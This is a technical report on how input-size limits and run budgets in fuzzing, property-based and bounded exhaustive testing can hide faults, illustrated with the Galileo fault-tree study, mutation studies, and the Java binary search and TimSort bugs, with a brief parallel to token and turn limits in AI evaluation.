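# What automated tests miss when dangerous behaviour needs large inputs, long contexts or large budgets

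## How automated tests limit input size, and what a limit can hide

In automated testing, one program runs another on many inputs and checks each result. Software developers use it to find crashes, security holes and wrong answers before their users do. People who evaluate AI systems use it to see how a model behaves across thousands of prompts. Both groups usually keep inputs small and runs short so that the tests finish in a reasonable time at a reasonable price. Some faults appear only on large inputs or in long runs, and tests limited in this way cannot find them.

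QuickCheck, a testing tool for the programming language Haskell, checks a programmer's statement about all values of a type by generating values and testing the statement on each. CS SYD's *Property testing in depth* (2020) uses it to test the statement that every integer is less than 100. The statement is false for nearly half the integers the type can hold, yet it passes all 100 tests. The generator draws each integer from between −size and +size, where size is an internal setting that starts small and has a default maximum of 100. No number of tests at the default settings would refute the statement that every integer is less than 1,000, because the generator never produces an integer that large.

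### Fuzzers, harnesses and coverage

A fuzzer is a program that automatically generates many inputs and watches the software under test for crashes and other errors. The harness is the code that passes each input to the software and sets its configuration and limits. In *libFuzzer*, which comes with the LLVM compiler project, the core of the harness is a single function that receives each input as an array of bytes.

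Most modern fuzzers use code coverage, the share of a program's code that a set of tests has executed, to guide their choice of inputs. LibFuzzer makes random changes to a collection of sample inputs, called the corpus. When a changed input reaches code that no earlier input reached, libFuzzer adds it to the corpus and builds on it. The manual demonstrates this with a function that crashes only on input beginning with "HI!". The function checks one character at a time, so each correct character leads to a new line of code. In the sample log, libFuzzer reaches new code at its 144th, 157th, 1,345th and 1,696th inputs and crashes the function soon after, whereas blind guessing would have to search 16.8 million possible three-byte combinations.

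In this report, a size limit is a cap on how large a test input may be, measured in bytes, elements, pixels, turns or tokens. A budget is a cap on the time, memory, tokens, turns or money a test run may use.

### Why testers set limits

GitHub's *Bugs that survive the heat of continuous fuzzing* explains why large inputs defeat fuzzers by noting that an input of n bytes can take 256^n forms. Four bytes allow 4.3 billion inputs. At 1,000 inputs a second, trying them all would take seven weeks, and trying every eight-byte input would take more than 500 million years. A limit of a few thousand bytes therefore still leaves far too many inputs to try them all, but smaller inputs make a random change more likely to hit a part of the input that matters.

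*Performance Tips*, a guide for the fuzzer American Fuzzy Lop (AFL), uses an example to show why small test files are more efficient. Suppose the fuzzer flips one random bit per run, and exactly one bit in the file triggers a security bug. A 100-byte file has 800 bits, so the chance of hitting the right one within 1,000 runs is 1 − (1 − 1/800)^1000, or 71%. The chance falls to 11% for a 1 kB file and 1% for a 10 kB file. The 10 kB file may also take five to ten times as long to process as the 100-byte file, making the test something like 500 times less efficient overall. The guide therefore recommends testing an image parser on a 16×16 picture rather than a holiday photograph. The example assumes that the extra bytes have nothing to do with the bug. If the bug depends on there being many bytes, the calculation is no reason to prefer the small file.

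Running time can also grow much faster than the input. The settings file *fuzz env file.options*, in a copy of the source code of systemd (the software that starts and supervises services on most Linux systems), caps test inputs at 65,535 bytes. According to the developers' note, the parsers often contain quadratic algorithms, in which doubling the input roughly quadruples the time. The developers left the algorithms alone because real inputs almost always have few elements and come from trusted sources, and because they were looking for memory errors and cared less about speed. This seems reasonable, but the cap depends on an assumption about real inputs that the tests don't check.

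Limits also protect the computers that run the tests. According to AFL++, the maintained successor to AFL, programs under test may take up gigabytes of memory or fill the disk with junk files. Many projects also share the same computers. OSS-Fuzz, Google's free fuzzing service for open-source software, covers more than 1,300 projects by GitHub's count, and a single test that runs for an hour leaves an hour less for other work.

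### What the common tools do by default

QuickCheck and Hypothesis, a similar tool for Python, do property-based testing, in which the tester states a general property and the tool looks for a value that breaks it. The defaults for these tools and the two fuzzers come from LLVM's manual, AFL++'s *config.h* (the settings file that developers compile into the fuzzer), QuickCheck's source code, and Hypothesis' *Configuring test settings* and *settings.rst*.

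| Tool | Largest input | Time per input | Inputs per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| libFuzzer | guessed from the corpus; 4,096 bytes without one | 1,200 seconds | no limit |
| AFL++ | 1,048,576 bytes (1 MB) | 1 second at most | no limit |
| QuickCheck | size parameter of 100 | no limit | 100 |
| Hypothesis | internal limit, value undocumented | 0.2 seconds | 100 |

LibFuzzer begins with very short inputs and raises the length limit as the run goes on, up to a configured maximum. In the "HI!" log, the limit is 4 bytes at the 144th input and 17 bytes at the 1,696th. A short run may therefore end long before it tries anything near the maximum, and a one-minute run and a week-long run with the same maximum may test very different lengths. Testers can also lose this gradual growth without choosing to. In *Set `len_control` option for fuzz targets*, a ticket for Mozilla's cryptographic library NSS,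 mdauer explains that libFuzzer switches the growth off when testers supply their own code for changing inputs. The team had just raised some length limits, and starting with very large inputs slowed the tests down, so it turned the growth back on explicitly.

Debian's *afl-fuzz(8)* manual page lists AFL++'s 1 MB input cap as an option that testers can set for each run. Raising the underlying constant takes more work because several other source files depend on it, and a comment beside it gives 100 MB as the recommended maximum.

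LibFuzzer reports an input as a failure if it takes 20 minutes or uses more than 2,048 MB of memory. The practical time limit is much lower, because a fuzzer that needs to test hundreds or thousands of inputs a second cannot spend minutes on many of them. GitHub puts this limit at 1 to 10 milliseconds, and LLVM recommends libFuzzer for code with fairly small inputs that each take less than 10 milliseconds.

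In property-based testing, "size" is a looser idea. CS SYD describes it as guidance to the generator that should make complicated faults more likely to show at larger sizes, while letting the tester stop values from growing without bound. Testers need that control because nested data grows quickly. If QuickCheck fills a list with up to n elements, and each element is a list of up to n elements, the total grows with n², and one more layer makes it n³. Dividing the size among the elements instead keeps running times predictable but makes some failures harder to reach.

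QuickCheck has moved towards testing with smaller integers. The changelog of QuickCheck (2026) records that the standard integer generator has produced only "fairly small numbers" since version 2.7, in 2014. In 2018 the developers extended this to unsigned machine integers and listed the change under "Silently breaking changes", because projects that upgraded still compiled and passed their tests, but on a narrower range of values. Testers can use the Large modifier to get the whole range.

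Running fewer tests can also lower the maximum input size. In test.check, a testing tool for Clojure, the first trial has size 0, the second size 1, and so on up to 199, and then the cycle repeats. The developers start small to catch easy bugs quickly and to test edge cases such as empty lists. A tester who cuts the run to 50 trials to save time therefore also cuts the largest size to 49, perhaps without noticing.

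### The same limits in AI evaluation

Evaluators of language models measure length in tokens, the units of text, often parts of words, that a model reads and writes. The context window, the model's own size limit, is the largest number of tokens it can take into account at once, and evaluators often stay well below it. In a conversation, a turn is one message and its reply. For an agent, a language model that uses tools and acts over many steps towards a goal, a turn is one step. Budgets cap the tokens, turns, hours or money that an evaluation may use. In some cyber tests, a model shows a capability only when the token budget is large enough.

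The reasons for limiting input size in fuzzing also apply to language models, with larger numbers. If a model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^50 possible ten-token prompts, nearly all of them gibberish. Computation also grows faster than the length of a conversation, because the model has to process the whole conversation so far before each reply. If each turn adds 500 tokens, a 50-turn conversation makes the model process about 640,000 tokens in total, compared with 25,000 for 50 separate one-turn conversations. Storing intermediate results reduces this computation, but a long test still takes more than a short one. Testing language models also involves two difficulties with no close parallel in fuzzing. A crash is easy to detect automatically, but someone (or another model) has to read a reply to judge whether it was harmful. And a model can answer the same prompt differently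 on different occasions, so one harmless reply doesn't show that the prompt will never produce a harmful one.

### Rare faults and impossible ones

A clean result can miss a fault because the inputs that trigger it are rare among those the tests draw from, or because there are no such inputs among them at all. These call for different remedies, and it is easy to confuse them. Take a few lines of C that count the newlines in a file:

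```c
uint16_t lines = 0;
for (size_t i = 0; i < size; i++)
    if (data[i] == '\n')
        lines++;
```

The 16-bit counter can hold values up to 65,535, so at the 65,536th newline it goes back to zero. This is an integer overflow, in which a result is too large for the fixed number of bits that stores it and the program stores a wrong value. If the program then reserves memory for `lines` lines, it reserves far too little and writes past the end of that memory.

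No file shorter than 65,536 bytes can trigger this fault. libFuzzer's default limit of 4,096 bytes therefore rules it out, and a year of fuzzing gives no more information about it than a minute would. systemd's limit also rules it out, because it is one byte too low. Under AFL++'s 1 MB limit the fault is possible but presumably rare, since the file must contain a very large number of newlines. Of the three limits, this is the only one under which a longer run helps. Real faults can require much larger inputs. GitHub cites one in the XML library libxml2 that needs more than 2 GB, about 2,000 times AFL++'s limit. Researchers disagree about how common such faults are, and some hold that most faults can be triggered by at least one small input.

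Running more tests does help find rare faults. Hypothesis runs 100 examples by default, a compromise for test suites that developers run all the time. Its own developers have seen new bugs turn up in SymPy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics, after several million examples.

The rule of three also gives a simple bound for rare faults. If each test fails independently with probability p, the chance that n tests all pass is (1 − p)^n. The largest p that keeps this chance at or above 5% is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is very close to 3/n. So 3,000 tests without a failure put the failure rate below about 0.1% with 95% confidence. The 100 cases of a default QuickCheck or Hypothesis run, if they all pass, only put it below about 3%.

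The bound assumes independent tests, so it does not apply directly to a coverage-guided fuzzer, which builds its inputs from earlier ones. More importantly for size limits, p is the failure rate among inputs drawn the way the tests drew them, so the tests give no bound for inputs above the limit. Suppose those 3,000 clean tests were representative of real inputs below the limit, and 2% of the inputs in real use are above it. The failure rate in use could then be as high as about 2.1%, with almost all of the failures coming from inputs above the limit. If an attacker chooses the inputs, how often large ones occur in ordinary use hardly matters.

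Budgets are somewhat easier to audit than size limits, because a run that exceeds its budget usually leaves a record. When an input exceeds libFuzzer's time or memory limit, libFuzzer counts that as a failure and normally saves the input for later inspection. If an input would have been too long, the fuzzer never generates it, so there is no record to inspect. Hypothesis discards examples that exceed its internal size limit and tries again without counting them, and it raises a warning only if there are too many. Its developers say that most tests do not come close to the limit.

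### Full code coverage with the failing value untried

High code coverage can make a clean result look stronger than it is. GitHub describes a web-server function that a fuzzer had run 1,910 times without finding anything. Slightly rearranged, its working part is:

```c
#define FRAME_SIZE 2156

uint32_t room = FRAME_SIZE * 2 - padding;
return content_length / room;
```

One test with a padding of 0 gives full line coverage. But a padding of exactly 4,312 makes `room` zero, and the division crashes the program. The client chooses the padding, so a single request can crash the server.

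Coverage guidance does not help here. Each correct letter in the "HI!" function reached new code, but in this function paddings of 10 and 4,311 run exactly the same lines, so the fuzzer does not keep the second and build on it. If the padding were a uniformly random 32-bit number, about one in two million campaigns of 1,910 attempts would find the fault. The rule of three would put the failure rate below 0.16%, which is correct but should not reassure whoever runs the server.

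Fuzzers partly make up for this by trying values that often cause trouble. The list in AFL++'s settings file includes 255, 1,024, 4,096 and 2,147,483,647, and AFL++ also adds or subtracts amounts up to 35. This works well for finding faults at the edges of number formats or common buffer sizes. But adding 35 to 4,096 gives only 4,131, which is short of 4,312.

GitHub also proposes measuring value coverage, which means sorting the values a variable can take into ranges and treating each new range as if it were new code. LibFuzzer has a related option, off by default, which according to LLVM can halve the speed and make the corpus several times larger. GitHub finds that this option, together with a compiler setting that traces divisions, would have caught the fault. The length limit would still have applied. If the server checks that the padding bytes are present, the failing request is more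 than 4,312 bytes long, but without a corpus libFuzzer limits inputs to 4,096 bytes.

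## A fault-tree analyser: the case for testing only small inputs

The best-known argument for testing only small inputs comes from Daniel Jackson, a computer scientist at MIT. His small scope hypothesis holds that most faults can be revealed by some small input. In his book *Software Abstractions*, he explains that flaws "arise from some shape being handled incorrectly", and that a troublesome shape usually turns up in small examples as well as large ones. For example, if a program loops forever when two folders each contain a link to the other, a tester can find the fault with only those two folders rather than a disk with a million files.

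Jackson built Alloy, a language and tool for checking software designs, on this idea. The user sets a scope, which caps the number of elements of each type. A scope of five covers every case with at most five network nodes, five packets, five identifiers and so on (Jackson, 2019, *Alloy*). Even at this scope, a single relation between five elements has 25 possible links, so it can take 2^25 (about 34 million) forms, and a design with five such relations has about 10^37 possible states. Alloy avoids checking each state separately by translating the question into a logic problem for a SAT solver, a program that either finds values that satisfy a set of logical conditions or shows that there are none.

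Checking every case below a size limit finds even the rare faults there, so a longer run within that limit would find no more. This method can miss only faults that need a larger case, and the hypothesis is that there are few of these.

Jackson reports that many case studies repeated the analysis at several scopes and found that a small scope would have revealed every bug discovered. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because a bug that needs a larger scope than anyone tried would not have been discovered. The hypothesis also began as a claim about designs, which can leave out details that code has to settle, such as how many bits store a number. The 16-bit newline counter described earlier has no small failing input, because the failure depends on how many newlines the input contains rather than how they are arranged.

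### Testing every fault tree up to a limit

Galileo is a program that estimates how likely a complex system, such as an aircraft, is to fail. NASA has used it on the International Space Station project. Engineers describe the system as a fault tree, in which basic events stand for component failures and gates combine them. An AND gate fails when all its inputs have failed. A spare gate uses one part until it fails, then switches to the next. Engineers can also add constraints. A functional dependency means that one failure immediately causes others, and a sequence constraint rules out failures in certain orders.

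In *Software Assurance by Bounded Exhaustive Testing*, Coppit, Yang and colleagues (2005) ran Galileo on every valid fault tree up to a size limit. The tested part of Galileo had 10,680 lines of code, according to Sullivan, Yang and colleagues (2004), who published the first results under the same title. The largest program previously tested this way with the same tools had 2,000 lines.

No single number measures the size of a fault tree, so the team set separate limits on the number of events (basic events plus gates), functional dependencies and sequence constraints. They based their target on two trees they knew were tricky to treat correctly. The first has six events, including two spare gates that share a part. The part comes in three identical copies, and when a copy fails it is unclear which gate was using it. The second tree has four events and a functional dependency that makes two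 parts fail at the same moment, although the gate above them depends on which failed first. The team therefore aimed for six events, one dependency and one sequence constraint.

A tool called TestEra generated the trees. The testers specified in Alloy what counts as a valid tree, and TestEra used a SAT solver to list every valid tree up to the size limit. It was designed to skip trees that differ only in the labels on their parts, since Galileo should treat them identically. As an oracle, or source of correct answers, the team used Nova, a second analyser that they had written directly from a formal specification of fault trees. Nova has almost no optimisations, which makes it easier to verify but too slow for large trees.

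The first attempts ran out of memory before TestEra had listed all the trees with three events, such as an AND gate with two inputs. This was partly because there were so many possible trees, and partly because the SAT solver was designed to find one solution quickly rather than to find all of them.

The team got further by using the solver only to generate the structure of the trees. This is the hard part, because a structure must obey all the rules (a tree must not contain a cycle, for instance). Filling in a component's failure rate is easy and has no effect on the structure. The team therefore replaced such details in the specification with placeholders. The solver generated abstract trees, and a simple script then replaced each placeholder with every permitted value in turn. One placeholder could stand for both an AND gate and an OR gate, because they obey the same structural rules.

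Sullivan and colleagues give these counts for trees without constraints:

| Events | Abstract trees | Complete trees |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 48 |
| 4 | 16 | 1,571 |
| 5 | 176 | 186,668 |
| 6 | 4,229 | 93,454,072 |
| 7 | 230,470 | not generated |

The abstract trees with seven events took about 75 hours to generate. The 2005 paper extends this to eight events, after correcting a mistake in the generator behind the earlier results. The team had at first used one placeholder for all five kinds of gate. But spare gates have extra rules about what they can connect to, which the script had to enforce, and the programmer got them wrong. The generator left out every tree with a one-input spare gate and every tree in which two spare gates share a part. Coppit and colleagues call these important cases to test. An exhaustive test covers only what its generator can produce, and a mistake like this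 can remove a whole class of small inputs without making any test fail. The team found it could guard against such mistakes by calculating how many trees there should be and comparing that with the number generated.

### The faults in Galileo, its specification and its checker

Sullivan and colleagues ran about 250,000 trees through Galileo and Nova in about a week. This covered all trees with up to five events and no constraints. They also report running the trees with up to four events and constraints. They could generate six-event trees but couldn't run them all, because Nova needed two minutes for each and all 93 million would have taken 355 years.

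The tests revealed eight faults in Galileo, three in the specification and three in Nova. One of the Galileo faults involved a spare gate that uses parts 1, 2 and 3 in that order, with a dependency that makes part 3 fail whenever part 1 does. If part 1 fails, the gate should switch to part 2 and keep working. Galileo counted the gate as failed and so overestimated the risk. Earlier tests had missed the fault because it needs an unusual combination of two features and because the wrong answer looked plausible.

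A fault in the specification took longer to understand. Galileo has a second, faster solver for trees in which the order of failures doesn't matter, and its answers should match the main solver's exactly. On some trees they didn't, and Nova's answers matched the main solver's. The testers assumed that the fast solver was wrong. But when experts worked through an example by hand using both methods, each method gave the same answer as the solver that used it. After a weekend, one of the experts found the explanation in the journal article that had shown the two methods to be equivalent. They are equivalent only if the failure probabilities are small enough, a condition that the specification had left out and that none of the programs checked.

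The tree that exposed this had only one gate and one basic event, which looks like strong evidence for the small scope hypothesis, but the fault also depended on a high failure rate. TestEra could not generate failure rates itself, so the testers filled them in from a short list of values. If they had listed only low rates, they would have missed the fault however large they made the trees.

Besides allowing more tests, small inputs let experts work out the right answer by hand whenever two programs disagreed, and let the team use a slow oracle that was easier to trust. A single fault tended to show up in many trees. The testers diagnosed one failing tree at a time, then either fixed the fault or marked every tree it affected, so that the next round would show only failures with other causes.

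Still, the team did not believe it had found all the significant faults. Its earlier work had uncovered interactions between features that arise only in trees with 15 or more events, and even a much faster computer could not test every tree of that size in a practical time. If Nova were a million times faster, testing all the six-event trees would still take about three hours. If the number of trees grew 500-fold again from six events to seven, as it did from five to six, testing all the seven-event trees would take about two months.

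In the study, tests limited to five events found real faults in Galileo, a tool that NASA was already using. Nobody knows what proportion of Galileo's faults the tests found, because the total is unknown.

### Measuring the proportion with planted faults

Researchers can measure the proportion if they plant the faults themselves. In mutation testing, a tool makes many copies of a program, called mutants, each with one small change, such as a plus sign turned into a minus sign. Researchers run the original and each mutant on the same inputs, and a test catches a mutant if its output differs from the original's.

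In *An Evaluation of Exhaustive Testing for Data Structures* (2003), Marinov, Andoni and colleagues tested ten Java data structures, with between 205 and 297 mutants of each, on every valid input up to a scope of five or seven. These tests caught more than 90% of the mutants for eight of the structures and just under 90% for the other two, and the slowest structure took less than four minutes. They also compared exhaustive testing with an equal number of inputs drawn at random from the next scope up. The random inputs caught fewer mutants for five structures, the same number for three and more for two. These results give some support to testing small inputs thoroughly before sampling larger ones, though doing so isn't always better.

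One mutant shows that a fault can appear only above a certain input size even when it involves no large numbers. The mutant changes a line in a loop that moves down a search tree while removing an element, so that the loop keeps repeating its first step instead of moving on. In trees with up to four nodes, the loop never runs more than once and the mutant behaves correctly, but with five nodes the loop has to run twice and the mutant never finishes. The four-node trees already execute all the code involved, so a tester who stopped once coverage was complete would have missed the fault.

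Oetsch, Prischink and colleagues (2012), in *On the Small-Scope Hypothesis for Testing Answer-Set Programs*, extended this work to answer-set programming, in which a programmer writes rules describing a problem and a solver finds all the solutions. They took 20 benchmark problems from a solver competition and generated up to 300 mutants of each by deleting a rule, dropping a "not", shifting a number by one and so on. They measured scope as the number of different constants in an input, such as the names of nodes and colours in a graph-colouring problem. These are four of their results:

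| Problem | Share of mutants caught at each scope |
|---|---|
| Graph colouring | 22% at 2, 43% at 3, 95% at 4 |
| Labyrinth | 6% at 6, 7% at 7, 94% at 8 |
| Hydraulic planning | 55% at 4 and 5, 70% at 6 and 7, 81% at 8 |
| Information extraction | 1% at 9 and 10, 26% at 11, 47% at 12, 75% at 13 |

Oetsch and colleagues conclude that small scopes are enough to catch every mutant that any input could catch. The scopes are small, but the results depend heavily on which one a tester picks. At scope 7, the labyrinth tests miss 93% of the mutants, and at scope 8 they miss 6%. When the catching rate stopped rising, the researchers took this as a hint that the scope was large enough, and then inspected surviving mutants by hand. If they had relied on the hint alone, they could have stopped too early on hydraulic planning, where the rate stays level twice before rising again. For information extraction,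 the rate was still rising steeply at the largest scope they report.

They also offer a way to choose a limit from the program itself. The limit should be slightly higher than the number of constants the program already mentions plus the largest number of different variables in any one rule. No benchmark needed more than a few extra constants. This is only a rule of thumb, and Oetsch and colleagues prove that no general method can decide whether passing every test up to a given scope guarantees that a program is correct, even for a very simple class of answer-set programs.

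A limit can also be so low that it excludes every valid input to a program. In *Finding Bugs with Specification-Based Testing is Easy!* (2021), the testing tool WyQC got its best results at a medium scope on 23 of 31 benchmarks. But one benchmark, for noughts and crosses, had no valid input until the tool considered arrays of nine elements.

In mutation studies, the original program serves as a perfect oracle, which ordinary testers lack. A 2025 re-evaluation of the answer-set results used actual test oracles instead. It found that small scopes can still reveal a high proportion of errors, but that the results vary between benchmarks and depend on having a suitable oracle.

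### How far planted faults resemble real ones

Mutation testing rests on the assumption that programmers usually write nearly correct programs, so small changes to a program, called mutants, imitate their mistakes. *A new perspective on the competent programmer hypothesis* (2021) calls the evidence for this inconclusive, citing one study in which mutants resembled real bugs and another in which they differed significantly.

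For size limits, the choice of mutations matters more than the overall resemblance. Marinov and colleagues swapped operators, variables and method calls. None of these changes narrows an integer or removes a buffer-size check, so their 90% result is weak evidence about faults of that kind, including those tied to an internal capacity or to overflow in sorting and searching.

Surviving mutants are also hard to interpret. Some behave exactly like the original program, and researchers try to exclude these equivalent mutants because no test could catch them. But at scope 7, a mutant that fails only on an input with 1,000 elements looks the same as an equivalent one. Marinov and colleagues inspected some survivors and retested others at scope 8, which helps but cannot rule out failures on much larger inputs. Oetsch and colleagues go further, suggesting that a mutant that survives a small scope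 be treated as most likely equivalent, based on the small scope hypothesis. That may be a sensible way to look for redundant code, but it would be circular to use it as evidence for the hypothesis.

Planted faults can therefore show that small inputs reveal many simple coding mistakes, and roughly how small those inputs can be. Researchers have to study real failures to learn what share of them small inputs can reveal.

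### Three machines or a thousand

*Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures* (Yuan, Luo and colleagues, 2014) studied 198 randomly selected failures that users had reported in five distributed systems, which store or process data across many machines. In a talk, McCaffrey (2016) quotes the paper's findings that three or fewer machines can reproduce 98% of the failures and that 90% require no more than three input events. This is strong evidence for small test clusters, because users had run into these failures in practice.

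Three machines are enough to run the sequence of events that causes a failure, but a tester first has to find that sequence, which is harder. The order of events mattered in 88% of the failures that needed more than one event. According to a reader's summary of the paper (2021), the events also had to come with specific inputs from a large space of possibilities. A system with 1,000 possible events would have a billion ordered sequences of three.

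Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) found a similar pattern in other kinds of software, where failures came from combinations of relatively few conditions. They conclude that testing all small combinations can be as good as testing everything if each variable has only a few possible values. This conclusion doesn't apply to sizes, since the length of a file can take far more than a few values.

Other bugs, called scalability bugs, appear only in large clusters. A made-up example shows how these can be consistent with Yuan and colleagues' result. Suppose that whenever a machine joins a cluster of n machines, every machine recalculates which machines store which data, taking 10n³ nanoseconds. A machine can't answer messages while it calculates, and the others treat it as dead after five seconds of silence. The calculation takes less than a microsecond with three machines and a hundredth of a second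 with 100. At about 800 machines it takes more than five seconds, and healthy machines start being treated as dead. If that sets off further recalculations, the cluster may never recover.

A three-machine test can run every line of this code, in every order of events, and find nothing wrong. This is compatible with the 98% figure, because the remaining 2% is about four failures in the sample that needed more than three machines. The sample also includes only failures that users reported. If most users run small clusters, faults that only a few very large operators can trigger will make up a small share of those reports.

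The hypothesis is about how many faults small inputs reveal, and it gives each fault equal weight. Suppose a program has 100 faults and small inputs reveal 98 of them. If each of those 98 would waste one hour of users' time and each of the other two would waste 500 hours, fixing the 98 prevents less than 9% of the harm. The real share could be much higher or lower, and Jackson's reasoning doesn't help us estimate it, because it is about which shapes make a program fail and doesn't address how much harm the failures do. In the cluster example, the fault brings down only systems with hundreds of machines, which probably have the most users.

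## Binary search and TimSort: faults that need very large arrays

The cluster in that last example was made up, but Java's standard library really did contain a fault that no small test could trigger. It was in binary search, which finds a value in a sorted array by looking at the middle element, discarding the half that cannot contain the value, and repeating. Bloch (2006), in *Extra, Extra*, printed the code, which he had written himself. This is the main part:

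```java
int low = 0;
int high = a.length - 1;

while (low <= high) {
    int mid = (low + high) / 2;
    int midVal = a[mid];

    if (midVal < key)
        low = mid + 1;
    else if (midVal > key)
        high = mid - 1;
    else
        return mid; // key found
}
```

The fault is in the line that averages `low` and `high`. A Java `int` can hold values up to 2^31 − 1, or 2,147,483,647. If the sum is larger, it overflows to a negative number and stays negative when halved. Java then stops with an error because an array has no negative positions. In C, the result is unpredictable.

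OpenJDK's *JDK 5045582* (2004), a bug report to Java's developers, includes a short program that triggers the fault. It creates an array of 1.1 billion bytes, all of them 0 except the last, which is 1, and searches for the 1. Every middle element is too small, so `high` stays at 1,099,999,999 while `low` rises:

| Step | low | low + high |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1,099,999,999 |
| 2 | 550,000,000 | 1,649,999,999 |
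| 3 | 825,000,000 | 1,924,999,999 |
| 4 | 962,500,000 | 2,062,499,999 |
| 5 | 1,031,250,000 | 2,131,249,999 |
| 6 | 1,065,625,000 | 2,165,624,999 |

The sixth sum is too large for an `int`, so Java stores 2,165,624,999 − 2^32, which is −2,129,342,297. Half of that, rounded down, is −1,064,671,149, the position in the report's error message.

The fault can appear only in arrays of at least 2^30 + 1 elements (about a billion), one more than the threshold Bloch gives. In an array of 2^30 elements, the last position is 2^30 − 1, so the sum of `low` and `high` is at most 2^31 − 2, which fits in a signed 32-bit integer. With one more element, a search for the last element can reach a 31st step with `low` and `high` both at 2^30, and their sum, 2^31, overflows. A tester who relied on Bloch's threshold and tried exactly 2^30 elements would see the faulty code pass.

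### Why the fault lasted so long

An array of 2^30 + 1 four-byte integers, the smallest integer array that triggers the fault, takes up 4,294,967,300 bytes, or about 4.3 GB. A 32-bit program can address only 4,294,967,296 bytes, so the array could not fit in memory on the 32-bit computers of the time. An array of single bytes of the same length needs only about 1.1 GB, but few people search a sorted array of a billion bytes.

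Bloch says the fault went unnoticed in Java's library for about nine years. It had survived for two decades in *Programming Pearls*, Jon Bentley's well-known textbook, even though Bentley had proved his version correct and tested it. Bloch points out arrays of this size were inconceivable when Bentley wrote the book in the 1980s. Small arrays also execute every line of the function, so a tester who measured code coverage would have had no reason to try a larger one.

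The simplest fix is to replace the faulty line with `low + (high - low) / 2`. The difference cannot overflow, and adding half of it to `low` gives a position no higher than `high`. Java programmers can also write `(low + high) >>> 1`, which treats the sum as an unsigned number before halving it. Two positions add up to less than 2^32, so the unsigned sum fits in 32 bits. The 2004 report had already proposed this fix, and its author had found similar calculations elsewhere in the library. Bloch's first fix for C was unreliable because it added the two numbers before converting the sum to unsigned, and the C standard leaves the result undefined if a signed addition overflows. He corrected it in 2008 after a reader pointed this out.

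In *Big.java*, Buchholz (2006) tested the repaired code for the fault but noted that a proper test "requires too much memory". The full version needs 25 GB, so by default the test uses arrays of 1,071 (2^10 + 47) elements, a size at which the old code would also pass.

A second test by Buchholz (2006) needs much less memory. It creates a list whose reported size is 2^30 + 47 but stores only the four nonzero elements, and returns zero for every other position. This works because a binary search reads at most 31 elements of such a list. However, it tests the library's list search, which is separate code from the array search.

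Bertrand Meyer points out in Communications of the ACM that the fault depends on how large the position numbers are, and that the number of elements matters only because Java numbers them from zero. In a language such as Eiffel, where an array's positions can start at any number, a tester could have triggered the same overflow with a handful of elements at high positions.

### TimSort's broken rule

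TimSort, which Tim Peters designed for Python in 2002, is Java's default method for sorting objects. The source file published by Oracle (2009) lists Bloch as the author of the Java version, and its binary search uses the corrected `>>>`. But the Java version had a different fault that also caused a crash only on very large arrays.

TimSort divides an array into runs, stretches that are already in order, and merges them in pairs until only one is left. If a run is very short, TimSort first extends it to a minimum length, between 16 and 32 elements for all but the smallest arrays. It keeps the lengths of the runs still waiting to be merged on a stack, a list where a program adds items at one end and normally removes them from the same end.

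Each time TimSort adds a run to its stack, it is supposed to merge runs until each one is longer than the next newer run, and longer than the next two newer runs combined. If this rule holds, run lengths grow at least as fast as the Fibonacci numbers, by a factor of about 1.6 per entry from newest to oldest, so the stack stays short even for enormous arrays. Java's developers relied on this when they reserved a fixed 40 stack entries for sorting large arrays, and fewer for small ones.

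The code checked the rule only for the newest three runs. Suppose an array of 305 elements consists of runs of 130, 90, 30, 20 and 35. The first four obey the rule, so no merging takes place:

- The stack is 130, 90, 30, 20, and TimSort adds the 35.
- The 30 is now too short, because 20 + 35 = 55. TimSort merges it with the 20, so the stack is 130, 90, 50, 35.
- The newest three runs obey the rule, because 90 is more than 50 + 35 and 50 is more than 35. TimSort stops merging.

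It never looks at the 130, which is now shorter than the next two runs together (90 + 50 = 140).

This does no harm by itself, because the stack has plenty of room and TimSort still sorts the array correctly. But a run that breaks the rule is shorter than the developers assumed possible, so more runs can fit into an array of a given size. If enough runs break the rule, the stack, which holds 40 entries, needs a 41st, and Java stops with an error. The smallest array that can cause this has 67,108,864 (2^26) elements, in a very particular arrangement of runs. TimSort's minimum run length drops to 16 whenever the array's length is an exact power of two, so more runs fit.

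A tester waiting for a crash would therefore have needed 67 million elements in the right pattern, but checking the whole stack against the rule after each merge could have revealed the fault with 305. TimSort is a counterexample to the small scope hypothesis if only the crash counts as a failure, but supports it if breaking the rule counts too.

### How an attempted proof exposed it

No test had found the fault in TimSort that occurs with the largest arrays. De Gouw and de Boer recount that their research group and its partners came across it in 2013 while trying to prove TimSort correct.

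A formal proof can cover every array length at once because it uses symbols in place of particular values. The team first wrote a specification that states in logic what must be true when each part of the code starts and when it finishes. They then used KeY, a theorem prover for Java, to check that the code meets the specification. KeY does most of the steps automatically, and a human expert does the rest.

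For the merging code, the team had to prove that if the stack obeyed the rule before TimSort added a run, it would obey the rule again after merging, whatever the lengths of the runs. This is false, and the team discovered that in an afternoon just by writing the specification precisely. When they tried the proof in KeY anyway, it got stuck on a case in which the newest three runs obeyed the rule and the fourth did not. That case also pointed to the repair, which was to check one more run.

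The team made that change and proved that the repaired code keeps to the rule, never runs out of stack space and always finishes. The proof took more than two million steps, about 5,000 of them by hand, and the specification was 460 lines long for 928 lines of code. KeY could not verify two long merging methods because they had so many possible paths that it ran out of memory. Neither method uses the stack, so the proof that the crash was fixed still holds, but the team had not proved that TimSort always sorts correctly.

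### Two repairs to the stack size

The maintainers could have fixed the rule by checking it one run further down the stack, or left it broken and allocated a longer stack. They lengthened the stack twice, and it was still too short both times.

OpenJDK's *JDK 8011944*, an earlier report of the fault, had suggested both repairs but warned that for a longer stack "it is not easy to prove how much space would suffice". The maintainers lengthened the stack from 19 to 24 entries for medium-sized arrays and left it at 40 for large arrays. The proof team then showed that 40 was also too few. Their report, OpenJDK's *TimSort fails with ArrayIndexOutOfBoundsException on worst case long arrays*, again offered both repairs and gave 49 as a sufficient length.

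Priima (2015) proposed the change to 49 in *8072909*. One reviewer asked whether he had considered repairing the rule. Another, David Holmes, asked where 49 came from and "how do we know this is now 'big enough'?" Priima replied that the number appeared in the team's paper and that a test with 2,147,483,644 elements had passed. The test was weaker evidence than it seemed, because it built its array with the same method the team had used to calculate the worst case. If the method missed a worse array, the test would miss it too.

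The team had checked the repaired rule by machine, but had worked out the other repair's figure of 49 by hand, in an argument they considered too intricate to mechanise. The repaired rule was only about 0.3% slower on average in the team's benchmarks, so speed was not much of a reason to avoid it.

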